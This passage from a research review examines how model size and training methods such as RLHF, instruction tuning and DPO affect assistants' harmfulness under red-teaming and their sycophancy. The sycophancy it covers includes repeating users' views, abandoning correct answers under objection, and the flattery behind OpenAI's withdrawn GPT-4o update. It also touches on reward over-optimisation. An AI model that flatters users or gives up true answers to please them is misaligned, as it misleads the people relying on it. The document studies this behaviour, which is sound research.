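The 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, with more than 1,100 for each of the 12 assistants. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The team also had a preference model score every reply for harmlessness and recorded the lowest score in each conversation.

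By this score, RLHF assistants got harder to provoke as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend. But the crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind. The well-known result therefore depends on the type of score that RLHF trains a model to maximise. A larger model may just be better at getting a high score, and over-optimisation can raise a score without improving the replies. The human ratings are also noisy. When three reviewers judged whether an attempt had succeeded, their agreement was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, this noise shouldn't hide a large trend over so many conversations.

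The design separates size from training signal, because all four kinds of assistant came from the same three language models. Size alone made little difference, as the plain assistants show. The human comparisons can't explain the RLHF slope by themselves, since the best-of-16 assistants relied on the same preference models and had a flat curve. Those assistants were the hardest to provoke into harmful replies, and RLHF matched them only at 52 billion parameters. The RLHF slope may therefore reflect small policies' failure to learn what the preference model could already recognise. If so, it might not continue beyond the point where the curves meet. None of the assistants learned from human demonstrations of harmless replies, so the experiment can't compare RLHF with training on such demonstrations.

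Three sizes are also very few. If size had no effect and the results varied at random, three scores would come out in rising order one time in six, and at least one of four kinds of assistant would show a rising trend about half the time.

Newer evidence on harmfulness doesn't separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of model size. *Code Red!* (2025) reports that larger models gave fewer harmful answers to programming requests, but notes that organisations able to train very large models may also spend more on safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews published trends, including a study in which resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

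### Repeating a user's views

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their test, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question with no agreed answer. Later accounts agree that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often, but they differ on the effect of RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) say that RLHF neither added to the behaviour nor removed it. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) say in one place that RLHF increased it and in another that it only sometimes did.

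Wei and colleagues ran the same test on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8 percent, and going to 540 billion raised it by another 10 percent. Instruction tuning, which here meant imitating answers to many tasks, raised agreement by 26 percent in the smallest model. So both size and imitation can increase sycophancy without human rankings. The trend with size isn't universal, though. Yao and colleagues cite a rerun of one of the tests in which OpenAI's pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy.

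The content of the demonstrations can also change the direction of the trend. Wei and colleagues found that their instruction-tuned models, whatever their size, tended to agree with obviously false sums when the user endorsed them. The team then trained the models briefly on made-up examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. After this training, resistance to false sums rose steeply with size. The larger models rejected them almost every time, but the 8-billion-parameter model always agreed with them, even when the user gave no opinion. The team suspects that this model was too small to tell which claims were true, and so couldn't learn the intended rule.

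### Giving up a correct answer

Agreeing with an opinion may be harmless, but abandoning a correct answer is a mistake. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how abandoning correct answers changes with model size. The researchers tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one true and one false answer. For each model, they kept only the questions where it favoured the true answer without pressure. They then added a sentence endorsing the false answer, such as a user's belief or an expert's opinion.

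The team measured how strongly a model favours the truth by its lead:

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The model changes its answer only if pressure reduces S by more than its initial value. For example, a reduction of 3 changes the answer when S starts at 2, but a reduction of 4 does not when S starts at 5. A model can therefore become less likely to change its answer even if the same pressure still reduces S by as much as before.

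Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones gave in less often, whether their initial leads were small or large. Base models, which have only had pretraining, showed no clear trend. The team also compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models of the same size and family. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Tuning therefore seems to make robustness increase more steeply with model size, and researchers who studied only small models could conclude that tuning is harmful.

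The leads themselves are harder to interpret. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median lead grew by 2.9 in base models and 7.7 in tuned ones, but leads were also spread about four times as widely in tuned models. The rate of changed answers is safer evidence, because multiplying every lead and every push by four wouldn't change any answer. "Tuned" here means a developer's entire process after pretraining, which can include demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning, so the result can't show which of them changed the slope.

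Yao and colleagues found less evidence that the slope changes at larger sizes. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where post-training multiplied the lead by 2 to 20. This multiplier held at every size in a check on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Much of the extra benefit of size that De Marez and colleagues found may therefore come from the smallest models.

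The results differ in conversation. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested base and tuned models in five-turn conversations. In debates, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user disagreed without giving reasons. In another test, the user kept defending a stereotype that the model should have challenged. The table shows how often a model that had taken its assigned side still held it after the first objection, and roughly how many turns it resisted the stereotype.

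| Model | Debate, base | Debate, tuned | Stereotype, base | Stereotype, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 71% | 15% | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 89% | 100% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100% | 99% | 1.99 | 1.39 |

In debates, tuning made the small models much worse at holding their side and had almost no effect on the large ones, so the tuned curve is much steeper. Apart from the smallest Qwen model, the base models already held their side at least 89 percent of the time and had little room to improve. With stereotypes, base and tuned models improved with size at similar rates, and the tuned models stayed behind. The same training can change the slope for one behaviour and only the offset for another. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the base models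 needed example conversations in the prompt to take part.

These results also help explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to a claim placed in the question, and give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected afterwards without naming an alternative, base models mostly kept their answer, while every tuned model gave in more often than its base. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models generally give in much less than tuned models. A trend measured with claims in the question is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to later objections, and vice versa.

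### What raters can see and like

Training on human rankings can reduce one unwanted behaviour and increase another because raters penalise only the faults they notice. An abusive reply is easy to spot, whereas a flattering mistake can look like a good answer. Suppose raters always choose an honest answer over a flattering mistake when they notice the mistake, but prefer the flattering answer 70 percent of the time when they don't. If they miss 60 percent of a small model's mistakes, the flattering answer wins 42 percent of comparisons, so training discourages flattery. If a larger model writes more convincingly and raters miss 80 percent, the flattering answer wins 56 percent, so training encourages it. Training on the same raters' rankings would still make both models less abusive.

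Some evidence supports the first step. De Marez and colleagues cite a study of human preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the next step, in which a reward model can learn from preference data that reward agreement that agreement is good in general, and training the policy then amplifies agreement. Training on simple approval can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other reward models that kept flattery in check.

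However, preference rankings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through each stage of training. After imitation training alone, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, came when one model went through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Human preferences could still be an indirect cause, because models already trained on preferences wrote many of the demonstrations.

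*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. When users challenged its correct answers to factual questions, the model gave in 12 percent of the time after imitation and 32 percent after DPO. Training it to imitate the preferred answers from the same pairs produced less than half as large an increase. Six other methods that learn from preferred or rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. The comparison between imitation and DPO is direct, since both used the same preferred answers, but it covers only one model size.

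The pairs contained almost no visible flattery. In about half of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a challenge, and OLMo seems to have learned this difference along with the difference in quality. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent, well below where it started.

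The effect depends on which models wrote the preference pairs, which helps explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues. In both studies, DPO made another model, Tülu 3, slightly less likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. But when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate at which it gave up correct answers more than doubled. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues gave OLMo 3 a series of increasingly forceful challenges and measured a rise from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. That is about 0.1 in log-odds, compared with 1.2 for the rise from 12 to 32 percent.

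As Blank and colleagues increased the number of preference pairs, sycophancy rose along a power law that closely matched the one for learning the preferences themselves. More preference data would therefore improve the intended behaviour but also increase sycophancy. Blank and colleagues did not fit an equivalent curve for imitation.

It is less clear whether the harm from preference training grows with model size. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), DPO increased sycophancy less in an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters than in those with 7 and 13 billion. The example with inattentive raters would lead us to expect the opposite. However, the 13-billion-parameter model belongs to an older generation, and three models again provide little evidence about a slope.

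Canale proposes a different measure, the training computation needed to reduce an unwanted behaviour to a fixed level. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, with an exponent of −0.05. For risky dispositions that the models expressed, the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the computation. For sycophancy it was 0.89, or nearly eight times the computation, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the computation grows more slowly than model size. Each behaviour had only one training method, so comparing training signals would require repeating the measurement with demonstrations and with rankings.
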